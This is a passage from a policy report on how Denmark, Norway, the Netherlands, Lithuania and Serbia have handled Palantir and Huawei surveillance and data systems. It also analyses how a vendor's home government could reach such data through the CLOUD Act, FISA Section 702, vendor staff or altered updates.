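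The dispute reached national politics in August 2026, when the Red-Green Alliance, a left-wing party whose support keeps the centre-left government in office, called for a ban on Palantir in the National Police, PET and all other public institutions. Its political spokesman, Pelle Dragsted, feared that the United States could use the software to obtain sensitive information about Denmark and Greenland, and said that Trump's government used every dependence to apply pressure. B.T.'s *Enhedslisten vil have forbud mod amerikanske Palantir i Danmark* (2026) reported that the party wanted money in the next budget for a Danish or European replacement but did not make the ban an ultimatum. Intelligence Online's *ChapsVision met la gomme pour déloger Palantir du Danemark* (2026) reported that ChapsVision, the French company that France has chosen to replace Palantir, was courting the Danish intelligence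 services that same month.

### The armed forces' test, talks and refusal

In a separate project, the armed forces wanted a "multi-domain" system, which combines information from land, sea, air and other fields of operation. They tested Palantir's software for two months in 2025.

Talks with Palantir continued at the height of the quarrel over Greenland. Egeris (2026), in *Midt i Grønland-kaoset forhandlet det danske forsvaret med Palantir*, describes meetings at the highest level and close correspondence between Palantir's Danish staff and the armed forces' buyers. Egeris, borrowing the intelligence service's words, writes that Trump was at that time willing to flex his economic and technological muscles against allies. The buyers may simply have been doing their job. Nobody is publicly known to have told them to exclude American products, and Palantir had a system they could try out at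 once.

Some English-language reports describe a signed contract. Desmarais writes in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor Palantir?* that Denmark had made a seven-year deal for Palantir's Maven and Foundry before it turned to local solutions. Danish reports do not support this. They describe a trial, negotiations and then an open choice of supplier. A headline on Computerworld's *Militær* page asked whether Denmark should choose Palantir, Netcompany or Systematic in a contest worth billions of kroner, which suggests that Palantir did not already have the contract. Egeris mentions a mysterious signature that came up in the correspondence, so the two sides may have signed something, but it could have been a trial licence, and the seven-year contract remains unconfirmed.

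In late October 2026 the newspaper Berlingske reported, from anonymous sources, that Palantir's software would not be among the options from which the parties behind Denmark's cross-party defence agreement would choose. B.T.'s *Forsvaret annullerer udbud om at levere ny krigssoftware* (2026) recounts this but gives no reason for the exclusion. The American threat to Greenland is the obvious explanation, and Intelligence Online names it as the reason Copenhagen was looking for a replacement for Palantir. The armed forces may also have had technical or commercial objections.

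The armed forces instead invited three Danish companies to bid. Systematic makes military command software and recently won an agreement with the Australian army. Terma makes defence electronics, and Netcompany builds IT systems for public authorities. According to Berlingske, all three had developed systems similar to Palantir's.

On 7 December 2026 it emerged that the armed forces had cancelled that tender as well. The chief of defence, General Michael Hyldgaard, gave two reasons in a written statement. He said it had become clear that the armed forces' operational needs required close, continuous work with several companies, in partnership with the armed forces' own AI centre among others. He also said the bids had "individually different strengths", which suggests that no single bid covered everything the armed forces wanted. Berlingske reported that the AI centre would now lead the development.

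### A new centre and Ukrainian data

The AI centre opened on 31 August 2026 in Lyngby, north of Copenhagen. At the opening, Hyldgaard said AI should help Denmark's forces win, "and win time", by finding patterns in information and giving commanders the best possible basis for decisions.

In November the defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, announced an agreement that gives Denmark access to a Ukrainian platform with millions of images and other data from the battlefield, which the centre can use to develop and train AI. A model has to learn from many examples to recognise a camouflaged vehicle in blurred drone video, and the Danish army has no recent war of this kind from which to collect them. *Danmark får adgang til kampdata fra Ukraine til forsvarsindustrien* (Graae, 2026) presents the agreement as a possible shortcut for Danish industry too. The data helps with recognising objects, but it helps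 less with the laborious part of a command system, which is connecting Danish radars, radios and supply records and exchanging the results with allies.

Cedar News' *Forsvaret står i alvorligt dilemma* (2026), a repost of a Danish article from 25 November, reports that the right-of-centre parties all think the government is taking far too great a risk with the Danish project and want Palantir to be considered again. The article calls Palantir's war software the best in the world.

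Their objection is stronger now than it was when Danish companies were still competing for the order. Under a normal contract, the winner would have had to deliver a working system to the armed forces and could have faced claims if it failed. Now the armed forces must coordinate several companies themselves, through a centre that is three months old, and Hyldgaard's statement, as B.T. quotes it, includes no price or delivery date. POLSAG is an awkward precedent for a state that wants to lead such a project. In the government's favour, the companies already have systems to build on, and the armed forces will not commit to one supplier, even a Danish one, before they know which parts work.

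### What changed between 2016 and 2026

The police's choice of Palantir in 2016 was reasonable by the standards they applied. They most feared another POLSAG, and Palantir delivered a working platform at a modest price. The United States was Denmark's closest ally, and Trump did not propose buying Greenland until 2019. No published evidence shows that American agencies have read Danish police data or that the US government has threatened to switch off POL-INTEL.

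Denmark's assessment changed because the conduct of its ally, the United States, changed, and a tender cannot control that. A vendor can promise a price, a set of functions and a server room in Denmark, but not how its home government will behave ten years later. Police platforms easily last that long. POLSAS, which POL-INTEL was built to search, dates from the 1980s and has remained in use through several US presidencies.

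The armed forces also had much more freedom to respond than the police. They had run a two-month trial, and no unit relied on the software, so they could refuse it and accept a delay. Thousands of police officers searched POL-INTEL as part of their work, and the police kept extending it during the crisis. Even Dragsted, who wants Palantir out of Denmark, accepts that the police cannot replace it immediately.

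## What have Norway, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Serbia done?

Denmark kept Palantir for its police but rejected it for its armed forces. Norway, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Serbia have faced similar decisions. Norway's customs service has extended its Palantir contract to 2030. The Dutch defence ministry wants to replace Palantir but expects to keep using it until at least mid-2028. Lithuania runs a central state data platform on Palantir's software and may buy more for its army. Serbia bought its system from Huawei, whose home government is China's.

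The evidence is uneven. Most of the Dutch account comes from ministers' letters answering parliament's questions. The Norwegian account depends on the press, including an interview with a customs official, and the Serbian one on journalists and campaign groups. Official statements describe Lithuania's partnership with Palantir, but the prices come from reporters.

### Norway's police and customs service

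The Norwegian police tried to introduce Palantir's software in a project called Omnia. The project failed, so it did not give officers a shared search platform like Denmark's POL-INTEL.

The customs service got further with the same vendor. It signed a contract with Palantir in 2017, according to The Barents Observer's *Norwegian Customs extends Palantir contract despite growing scrutiny*, and used the software to build TREFF, a system that connects its databases and supports "analysis, control, and intelligence". Staff have used TREFF since 2021. The service has signed a new contract that runs to 2030, with an option to extend it to 2035. If it uses that option, it will have been Palantir's customer for 18 years.

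Amnesty International in Norway wants the customs service to end its contract with Palantir. It cites reports in *The Guardian* that American immigration officers and the Israeli army in Gaza have used Palantir's technology to persecute people. Amnesty objects to what Palantir does for other customers, so better protection of Norwegian data would not satisfy it. Palantir told the broadcaster NRK that it was set up to support democratic institutions and builds protections for privacy and civil liberties into its products.

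There is also a dispute about the data. The newspaper *Morgenbladet* revealed that the customs service had moved its database, including personal data, to Palantir's cloud service. The Danish police, by contrast, say they keep POL-INTEL on servers in their own buildings. Jan Erik Ressem, who runs the customs service's IT division, told *The Barents Observer* that Palantir has no access to the encryption keys needed to read the stored data. In his view, this means neither Palantir nor the cloud provider can get at the data.

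Ressem also said that the service had considered what would happen if American authorities required Palantir to hand over the data, and that the measures in place made this "unlikely". That is more cautious than his statement about the keys. If nobody outside the customs service could read the data, a handover would give the Americans only encrypted files. But software normally has to decrypt data to search it, so the protection depends largely on where the decryption happens and who has access to those machines. Ressem has an interest in defending his service's purchase, and he acknowledged that confidentiality limits what it can disclose.

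Other parts of the Norwegian state have ties to Palantir. The armed forces have met the company to discuss military capabilities and possible contracts. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns 1.22 per cent of the shares, which makes it the largest direct European investor in Palantir, but a stake of that size gives Norway very little say in how the company behaves.

### What the Dutch government disclosed

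In July 2025 a Dutch member of parliament asked the defence ministry which of its units used Palantir. The state secretary for defence declined to name them, because the ministry had to keep its capabilities secret to protect its personnel (Tuinman, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie*). He confirmed only that the armed forces used the software on military operations to work with NATO partners.

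Nostra Patria (2026), a small news-summary website, identifies one user as the Special Operations Command, which handles covert missions by army commandos and marines. The source is weak, and the ministry's letters to parliament do not confirm the claim. The claim would fit Tuinman's reason for refusing, since special forces are the troops whose methods a ministry most wants to hide.

In September 2025 Six Dijkstra (2025) objected in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* that the police and the armed forces were using Palantir's software on databases about large groups of Dutch people, while Dutch regulators had no access to its source code. The Dutch parliament adopted a motion of his on making the government independent of Palantir, against ministers' advice.

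In April 2026 Follow the Money reported that the justice minister had failed to tell parliament about another contract, for a system used by the Royal Marechaussee, the military police force that guards the Dutch border. The minister, Van Weel (2026), replied on 5 June that he had left it out of his August 2025 answers to parliament because border control was then the migration minister's responsibility. The migration ministry has since merged into his own, which then released the contract under the freedom of information law. Members had also asked whether his earlier answer was wrong or incomplete, and he did not say yes or no.

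They had also asked for a list of all the government's dealings with Palantir since 2003. Van Weel replied that no central overview existed, because each service makes its own purchases. That may be normal administrative practice, but a government without such a list will struggle to judge how much it depends on a vendor.

### The Dutch plan to replace Palantir

On 1 June 2026, Follow the Money reported that Palantir could access secret defence data (Brommersma, 2026, *Omstreden techbedrijf Palantir kan bij geheime data van Defensie*). A member of parliament raised the report the next day, and Tuinman's successor, Derk Boswijk, promised a fuller explanation before the summer recess.

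On 9 June, Boswijk (2026) told parliament in *Schriftelijke beantwoording vragen commissiedebat materieel van 3 juni 2026* that a "two-track policy" had applied since the previous week. That was also the week of Brommersma's report, but officials may have been preparing the policy for months, so the timing does not prove that the report caused it.

Boswijk gave the details on 29 June in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). The ministry's main track is to develop a European system that helps commanders make decisions, while a second track keeps Palantir in use until that system works. Boswijk expects the basic version of the European system to be running by mid-2028, after which the armed forces can gradually withdraw Palantir's software.

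The ministry expects to need about two years for a basic replacement, but Boswijk set no date for switching off the last Palantir system. If the European project runs late, the withdrawal will too. Nostra Patria therefore overstated the commitment by describing it as a phase-out within two years.

There is a good chance it will run late. In June the ministry was still working out the technical building blocks and assessing how mature the European products were. Boswijk had invited his German and French counterparts to the Netherlands, and officials were also talking to Britain and Norway about developing a system together. Partners can share the cost, but they have to agree on what to build. Funding was also unclear. Boswijk wrote that the ministry was still calculating the necessary investment, but the Ministerie van Defensie's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support Systems’*, an internal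 note sent to him six days earlier, had described the investment as already included in the new defence plan. Neither document gives a figure.

Boswijk listed three safeguards for the interim. Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and the required security screening may access the network. All data stays under Dutch control in the ministry's private cloud in the Netherlands. Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and can see only metadata, which here means the data catalogue, records of where the data came from and usage statistics.

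If the safeguards work as described, a Palantir employee should not be able to open a secret report, which is hard to reconcile with Brommersma's headline. Boswijk did not say when the safeguards began, so the access Brommersma reported may predate them, or the ministry may disagree with him. Metadata can be sensitive too. If the usage statistics showed that a unit had opened pictures of the same foreign port forty times in a week, an outsider could guess where it was about to operate without seeing the pictures.

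Boswijk did not want to stop using Palantir at once because, he said, its products were technologically advanced, met the needs of military users seamlessly and gave the armed forces a clear advantage over potential opponents. His praise, like Daum's in Germany, is credible because he has decided against relying on the product. The ministry also wants to apply what it learns from Palantir's software to the European system.

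The Dutch police have made no comparable commitment. They use Palantir in an analysis environment called the Raffinaderij ("refinery") to combat serious organised crime and terrorist attacks. Van der Burg, the state secretary for the interior, told parliament on 1 September 2026 that a police team manages the software in police data centres and that the police share no data with the vendor (*Beantwoording Kamervragen Palantir*, 2026). He said the police are looking for alternatives to their existing systems but gave no date.

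A member of parliament had asked Van der Burg for the quickest route to a complete break with Palantir. He answered only that the defence ministry and the police were exploring alternatives. He added that the cabinet aimed to reduce "risky strategic dependencies" but would not name them publicly, and that fixed timetables for reducing them were unrealistic. A dependence would be acceptable once the risk of disruption was no longer high. Under that test, the government could keep an American product indefinitely if it judged the safeguards good enough.

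### Lithuania's state data platform

Lithuania began with a free trial. In the spring of 2020 Palantir offered its software to EU and NATO members to help them manage the Covid-19 pandemic, much as it did to Switzerland. According to LRT's *Lithuania signs multi-million deal after company rep hired by government* (2020), an investigation by the public broadcaster, the Lithuanian government signed an eight-month contract for free use on 1 April and was using the software five days later. It also hired a manager who had already left Palantir to run the project, explaining that he had the skills to start immediately.

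In May the government decided to turn its Covid-19 database into a central platform. In July the state purchasing body announced that it would buy a Palantir licence for €3.267 million. According to documents that LRT obtained, the state would also pay €3.62 million a year for 15 years. If that is right, the total was nearly €58 million, about twice what the Danish police paid Palantir between 2016 and 2025.

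The controversy was about how the government bought the platform. A group of other software companies wanted to compete but could not prepare a product in time, and the authorities refused to extend the deadline. The head of one of those companies claimed that the group could have built a platform for much less. Her estimate should be treated with some caution because she had lost the business, and the local representative of the German software company SAP said it was hard to judge whether Lithuania had overpaid. The head of the Statistics Department replied that the government needed a system immediately and could not have built one so quickly itself. She also said the former Palantir manager had no influence on the tender. Even so, a company whose software had been running in the government since April was much better placed to meet a summer deadline than one starting from nothing.

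The platform has since grown well beyond the pandemic. *Dirbtinio intelekto revoliucija karyboje* (2026), a review by the Martynas Mažvydas National Library of Lithuania, quotes the State Data Agency's description of a "state data lake" that runs on Palantir's Foundry. The agency has developed and maintained it since 2023, and it connects almost 500 state information systems. Researchers and officials can use it to work with sensitive health, energy and transport data. The platform is civilian, and most of its uses fall outside security-critical AI, but a foreign intelligence service with access to it would learn a great deal about how the country functions.

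Cooperation on defence followed in April 2023, when the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence announced a strategic partnership with Palantir to design new digital solutions. LRT's *US Palantir Technologies to set up regional hub in Vilnius* (2023) reported that the company was also planning a regional centre in Vilnius at the time. Neither announcement amounted to an army purchase.

Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, confirms that he is considering a Palantir system for the army (Ambrazaitytė, *Robertas Kaunas*). *Lietuvai sprendžiant dėl „Palantir“ sistemos, Andrius Kubilius pabrėžia europietiško analogo svarbą* (Ambrazaitytė and Perminas) reports that the State Defence Council, which brings together the president and the country's senior political and military leaders, decided in October 2026 to keep studying the idea. It also reports a note of caution from Andrius Kubilius,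 the European commissioner for defence and a former Lithuanian prime minister, who stressed the importance of a European equivalent. President Gitanas Nausėda is more enthusiastic, and said during a visit to New York that Lithuania could become Palantir's technology centre on NATO's eastern flank (15min, *Nausėda*).

### Why American protection changes the calculation

Lithuania has fewer than three million people and borders both Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. It relies on NATO, and above all on the United States, to deter a Russian attack. A government in that position could reasonably think that American software adds little to the risk it already runs. If the United States became hostile enough to switch off the army's software, it would probably also refuse to send troops, and losing the troops would matter far more. Switzerland doesn't count on American troops, so an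 American platform would create a new dependence for its army.

A shared system also has practical advantages for an army that expects to fight beside its allies. Neighbouring Poland has signed a contract for Maven, the Palantir system that NATO already uses (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 30 November 2026).

This reasoning is flawed because interrupting a software service is much easier than abandoning an ally. An American president could threaten to interrupt the service during a quarrel over trade or territory while leaving the troops in place, and the dispute over Greenland has shown that such quarrels can happen inside NATO. If American troops did stay away in a crisis, the Lithuanian army would need its command system more than ever. American protection therefore gives Lithuania a good reason to prefer an ally's product, but it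 doesn't justify going without a fallback.

### Huawei's cameras in Belgrade

Serbia declares itself militarily neutral, has close relations with Russia and China, and has been a candidate for EU membership since 2012. Its police became interested in Chinese surveillance technology when police in China used photographs sent by Serbia to find a suspect within three days. In 2017 Serbia signed an agreement with Huawei for a "Safe City" project in Belgrade, with cameras and software that can identify and track people.

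Hundreds of cameras had appeared in the streets by October 2019. An Associated Press report carried by ANSA (2019) described protesters who were having second thoughts about joining anti-government demonstrations. The authorities said the system helped reduce crime. Critics feared that it would restrict personal freedom, expose political opponents to retaliation and let the Chinese government spy on Serbian citizens. Only the last of these fears depends on the vendor, because protesters who are afraid of the Serbian police would have as much to fear from cameras made in Serbia.

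When the SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group in Belgrade, asked where the cameras were, Serbia's interior ministry replied that the information was confidential, according to Biometric Update's *Human rights advocates criticize biometric surveillance systems in Belgrade, São Paulo* (2020). Researchers therefore pieced together details of the project from Huawei's website. CEPA's *A Disturbing Marriage* reports that the pages disappeared when the researchers made their findings public.

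Published camera numbers for Serbia are hard to compare because some are plans and others are counts. The original plan was for 1,000 cameras in Belgrade. In July 2021 Euronews reported that activists had located at least 1,200. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition vendor Huawei digs deeper into strategic Serbia* reports that by January 2022 the plan had grown to 8,100, most of them in Belgrade.

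Serbian data protection law, which resembles the EU's, requires an authority to write an impact assessment explaining why it needs a system and how it will limit the harm to people's rights. The SHARE Foundation and two other organisations analysed the interior ministry's assessment and found that it did not meet the legal requirements. Serbia's data protection commissioner confirmed their findings, according to the SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*. The ministry then rewrote the assessment twice, and according to CEPA the commissioner found it inadequate both times.

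These failures slowed the use of face recognition more than the installation of cameras. Kowalski (2021) found in *What's next for Huawei's Safe City project in Belgrade?* that the project was moving ahead despite the legal challenges. The authorities admitted that the cameras were capable of face recognition but insisted in 2021 that no such software was in use. Both statements can be true, because the police can install the cameras first and switch on the software later, and outsiders cannot easily tell when they do.

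Serbia's government also published a draft police law in 2021 that would have allowed biometric surveillance, the automatic identification of people by their faces or other physical features. It withdrew the draft after public protest, and did the same with a second draft in 2022. The police still had the cameras, but not the explicit legal permission to use them for biometric surveillance that the drafts would have given. In Denmark, by contrast, within a year of the purchase, parliament had passed the law that POL-INTEL needed.

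The technology had meanwhile spread beyond Belgrade. By June 2024, journalists at Radio Free Europe had found 42 local governments that had bought surveillance cameras, some of them with face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*. EU membership would bring Serbia under the AI Act, which restricts face recognition in public places but does not ban it completely. Membership would also not settle whether the cameras themselves are secure.

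| State | Product | Supplier's country | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Palantir software for customs (TREFF) and police (Omnia) | United States | Palantir's work for other customers; customs data in its cloud | Customs contract extended to 2030, with an option to 2035; police project failed |
| Netherlands | Palantir software for the armed forces and police | United States | Secrecy and dependence on one American vendor | Armed forces to withdraw it gradually once a European system works, expected from mid-2028; police exploring alternatives |
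| Lithuania | Palantir's Foundry for state data | United States | Price and a hurried tender | Platform connects almost 500 state systems; purchase for the army under study |
| Serbia | Huawei cameras capable of face recognition | China | Surveillance of residents without a proper impact assessment | Cameras installed; both draft laws on biometric surveillance withdrawn |

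## Can the vendor's home government reach the data?

It sometimes can, depending mostly on who runs the machines. If an American vendor keeps a customer's data in its own cloud, American courts and intelligence agencies have legal means of getting it, even when the servers are in Europe. If the customer runs the software on its own machines, an agency would usually need help from the vendor's employees or a secret way in. No published evidence shows that the US government has read a European army's or police force's data through Palantir's software.

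The vendor's home government could reach the data through a legal order to the vendor, the vendor's engineers, or secretly altered software. How well each method works depends on how the customer hosts its system.

### Four ways to host the same database

Suppose a police force wants to store the smuggling file from the earlier example. It can put the file in the vendor's cloud, as the Norwegian customs service has done with its database. It can use a national cloud, where the servers are in its own country but the vendor's administrators still run them, often through a local subsidiary. It can keep the servers in its own building and let the vendor's engineers in to install and repair the software. Or it can run an air-gapped system and hold its own encryption keys, the secret numbers needed to read the stored data.

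Real systems can fall between these types. The Danish police say POL-INTEL runs on servers on their own premises, and the Dutch defence ministry uses its own private cloud. Both are closest to on-premises deployment with vendor engineers.

### Criminal warrants and the CLOUD Act

American investigators in a drug case served Microsoft with a warrant for data the company kept on a server in Ireland. Microsoft contested the warrant, and in July 2016 a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover data stored abroad. Some other providers then refused similar orders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019).

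In March 2018 Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States (18 U.S.C. § 2713). The Supreme Court was about to decide the Microsoft case and dropped it as moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

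To get the contents of a customer's files, an investigator must first give a judge a sworn statement showing probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the place to be searched holds evidence of it. If the judge issues a warrant, the investigator serves it on the company, whose staff find the data and hand over a copy. The judge can also forbid the company to tell the customer. The investigator needs less proof to get records of who logged in and when.

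Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control", as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out. A vendor that stores readable data in its own cloud plainly meets the test. It also meets the test when it stores the data in a national cloud that its own administrators run, because the location of the servers is irrelevant. If a local subsidiary runs the cloud and the parent company has no login, the parent can argue that it lacks control, but a judge might answer that the parent can give the subsidiary instructions.

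The vendor is in a much stronger position to resist its home government's demand for data when the customer owns the servers, because it has sold a licence and normally keeps no copy of the data. An engineer's standing remote login could still count as control over the data, so a careful customer would not grant one. If the system is air-gapped, the vendor has no data to produce.

The law also covers only companies that provide communications services, or that offer computer storage or processing "to the public". A vendor that hosts a platform for a few government agencies could argue that it does neither. But the company need not be American. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a white paper by the law firm CMS, warns that cloud providers "with US connections" may have to disclose European customers' data. An American court must have jurisdiction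 over the company, which is easiest to establish when the company is in the United States.

A company can object that the US court has no jurisdiction over it, that it is the wrong kind of provider, that it does not control the data, or that the warrant is too broad or lacks probable cause. It can also argue that compliance would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for such conflicts, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States under the Act. Otherwise the company has to rely on the court's willingness to weigh the foreign law. The police force whose data is at stake may not know about the proceedings.

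The Justice Department stresses that a warrant does not permit "fishing expeditions". It wrote its paper to defend the law, but the requirement of a specific crime is a real limit. A CLOUD Act warrant would suit an American prosecutor seeking evidence about one smuggler with customers in Miami, but it would be a poor way to find out how many of a foreign army's tanks are ready to move.

### Foreign intelligence orders under Section 702

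Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad for foreign intelligence, with the help of American companies, even when no crime is suspected. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American defence, security or foreign policy, according to the definition in the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). A Greenland police report on protests against an American takeover would fit that definition.

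Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. It sets out how the agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. If the judges approve it, the agencies choose the individual targets themselves and direct providers to help. American officials estimate there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview by the community news site anoni.net.

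The agencies pick out a target by the phone numbers or email addresses it uses, which works well for email and messages. It is harder to see how they would apply this method to a police platform, where the records belong to cases and suspects rather than to a subscriber. A ministry looks like an easier target if it sends questions to a rented language model through accounts registered to its officials' email addresses.

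Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but existing orders remain valid until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. Supporters want to revive the law before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to do this through the annual defence bill, but on 18 November it was still uncertain whether the bill would include the renewal. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, a requirement that would not protect foreign users such as a police officer in Copenhagen.

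If Congress does not act, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). That would protect private citizens abroad considerably better, but it would help a foreign ministry or army very little, because FISA counts every part of a foreign government as a foreign power. Without a court order, the attorney general can authorise up to a year of surveillance of communication lines that only foreign powers use. In June, two Senate committee chairmen also urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted if the lapse left a gap.

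In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that must help. It added any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, with exceptions such as hotels and restaurants. The duty extends to the company's employees. Read literally, the law could cover a firm whose engineers maintain a police server. It is not publicly known whether the court would apply the law to a server inside a Danish police building.

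A provider can challenge a directive before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The government can ask the same court to enforce the directive, and a company that disobeys risks being held in contempt. The June lapse gives providers little extra ground for refusing. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court held that directives issued before the expiry remained binding, and Congress used similar wording this time. The Congressional Research Service also notes that companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits.

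The court's orders are classified, and a provider must protect the secrecy of the collection. So a vendor that sincerely promises to tell a customer about every request may be legally unable to keep that promise.

### What other governments can demand

European vendors are subject to similar laws. The Justice Department lists Denmark, France, Norway and Serbia among the states that claim authority to make companies produce data stored abroad. More than 60 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires them to give their authorities such a power over companies in their territory. If the Swiss army bought a hosted system from ChapsVision, it would have to consider what French authorities could demand.

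China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. If Huawei objected to a request, it could not count on an independent court to hear the case, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. In practice, whether China could reach Belgrade's data depends on who runs the servers and who can log in to them. Serbia's interior ministry has not made this information public.

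The Justice Department has an obvious interest in presenting the American law as ordinary, though its claim is reasonable as a matter of legal principle. But the power to reach data matters more when a country's companies hold much of the world's data, and few countries have a cloud industry comparable to America's.

### Access through the vendor's engineers

A vendor's engineers may see confidential records even when no one has ordered them to and they mean no harm. During installation, they need accounts that can read each database they connect. They may also need to test the connection on real records, because invented ones rarely contain the misspelled surnames and missing birth dates that cause errors.

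The vendor may continue to have access to the data when it provides support. If an analyst reports that a search for a suspect returns the wrong man, an engineer can find the fault most quickly by repeating the search and opening both records. Even an error log can contain sensitive information, such as the name the analyst typed in. The platform also gives access to more data than an older system would. Republik (2025) compared installing Palantir's software to integrating a whole operating system with access to, for example, all of an administration's separate data stores. An engineer with full rights on such a system could see the border log, the subscriber list and the patrol report together.

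The home government benefits only if somebody passes the data on. In the vendor's cloud, or a national cloud that the vendor runs, an administrator can copy files without entering a police building. The company may do this under an order, or an employee may do it privately for money or out of loyalty. If the system runs on the customer's own premises, an engineer would have to break the customer's rules to take the data out. A local employee who did so would probably be committing a serious crime and could not easily escape prosecution.

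The Dutch defence ministry's rule that only vetted Dutch nationals may access its network is useful because it gives the Netherlands legal authority over the people who do the work, although their employer remains subject to American law. In an air-gapped system with customer-held keys, the customer can keep vendor staff away from readable data most of the time. But if a serious fault occurs that the customer's own staff cannot fix, and the customer unlocks the data for a visiting engineer, the protection depends on the person watching the engineer's screen.

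### Secretly altered updates

The vendor signs each update, a package of new program code, with a private key, and the customer's system checks the signature before installing the update. The signature proves where the update came from but not that the code is harmless. Once installed, the new code usually has the same access as the old, so a hidden function could search a police database for certain names and copy what it found.

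Someone at the vendor could add such a function at a government's request, or an agency could break into the vendor and add it secretly. Russian intelligence used the second method against SolarWinds, an American software company, in 2020. Thousands of customers installed the altered update, and the intruders used it to enter several US government departments. The attack shows that the second method works, but not whether a vendor would cooperate with a government.

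The copied data also has to get out. If the system runs in the vendor's cloud, the data is already on the vendor's machines. If it runs on the customer's premises, the hidden function needs an outgoing connection, and a customer that blocks all unexpected traffic has a fair chance of stopping or noticing the transfer. An air gap removes that connection, so an agency would need somebody to carry the data out, perhaps on the disk an engineer uses to collect error reports, which is possible but slow and risky.

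A vendor would have strong commercial reasons to refuse. If customers discovered one such update, the company could lose most of its foreign government business. Yet some suppliers have cooperated in secret, the best-known being the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. A small customer can do little to check for itself. Even if it is allowed to read the source code, it has to confirm that the program on its servers was built from that code, and do so again after every update.

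### How the four arrangements compare

In the table, access is "straightforward" where the vendor already holds readable data or can open it as part of its normal work. "Vendor's active help" means someone at the vendor would have to do something outside that work, such as copying files from a customer's server or altering an update. A "covert breach" means an agency would have to secretly get past the customer's barriers.

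| Arrangement | Legal order to the vendor | Vendor's staff | Altered update or secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cloud | Straightforward | Straightforward | Vendor's active help |
| National cloud run by the vendor | Straightforward, though a separate local subsidiary may dispute the order | Straightforward | Vendor's active help |
| On-premises, with vendor engineers | Vendor's active help; unclear whether a court could compel it | Vendor's active help | Vendor's active help, plus a connection out of the building |
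| Air-gapped, with customer-held keys | Covert breach; the vendor has nothing readable to hand over | Covert breach | Covert breach |

Moving data from the vendor's cloud to a national cloud adds little protection if the same company runs both. Protection improves much more when the customer takes over the machines and the administrator accounts.

Encryption helps in the first two arrangements only if the vendor never has the keys. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* mentions the messaging service Signal, which could give a grand jury only an account's creation date and last connection date. Signal just passes on messages it cannot read. A data-integration platform, by contrast, has to search and compare the data it stores, which usually means decrypting it on the machine doing the work. If that machine belongs to the vendor, customer-held keys protect stored files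 much better than data in use.

An AI assistant can undo part of an on-premises system's protection if its language model runs in another American company's cloud. Each question then goes to that cloud, along with any records the platform attaches to help the model answer it. For that data, the police are in the situation described in the first row of the table, but with a different vendor.

### How much is proven

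American agencies collect data from American communications and cloud companies, and officials publish yearly estimates of the number of targets. Vendor staff's work inside security systems is also well documented. Company employees operate Maven at NATO, and Brommersma reported that Palantir could access secret Dutch defence data. The Swiss army's reviewers feared that Palantir's staff or software could pass a customer's data to an American agency, but nobody has shown that this has happened to a European customer.

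It is hard to know how reassuring this should be, because a secret order could affect a customer for years without the customer learning of it. But large surveillance programmes have come to light before, notably in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked its documents.

An intelligence agency may be able to reach the data without the vendor. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used its partnership with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on politicians in Germany, Norway and Sweden through Danish internet cables. A state that removed all American software from its ministries would still have to protect its networks from American and other foreign intelligence services.

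### Palantir's defence and the German refusal

Palantir usually answers that customers control their data and that the company neither owns nor resells it. In its privacy statement, Palantir describes itself as a "data processor" that follows its customers' instructions. It made a similar point in a reply that it sued to have Republik publish, which stated that customers use the software on data to which they already have lawful access. The Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich refused to order publication because Republik's article had not discussed where the data came from.

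The company also points to its engineering. In a March 2026 letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that it had built in strong privacy and data controls "irrespective of formal legal requirements". Such controls can limit which records a user may open and log what each user does. They can also restrict the vendor's engineers, provided that the customer's own staff assign the access rights and read the logs.

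Under Palantir's privacy statement, customers control their data in the sense that they decide what to do with it. This is a good answer to the fear that Palantir collects the data for its own business, but a weaker answer to the fear of an American order. Under the CLOUD Act, a company may have control of data because it is able to fetch it. A processor that hosts a police database can follow all of its customer's instructions and still possess the database when a warrant arrives.

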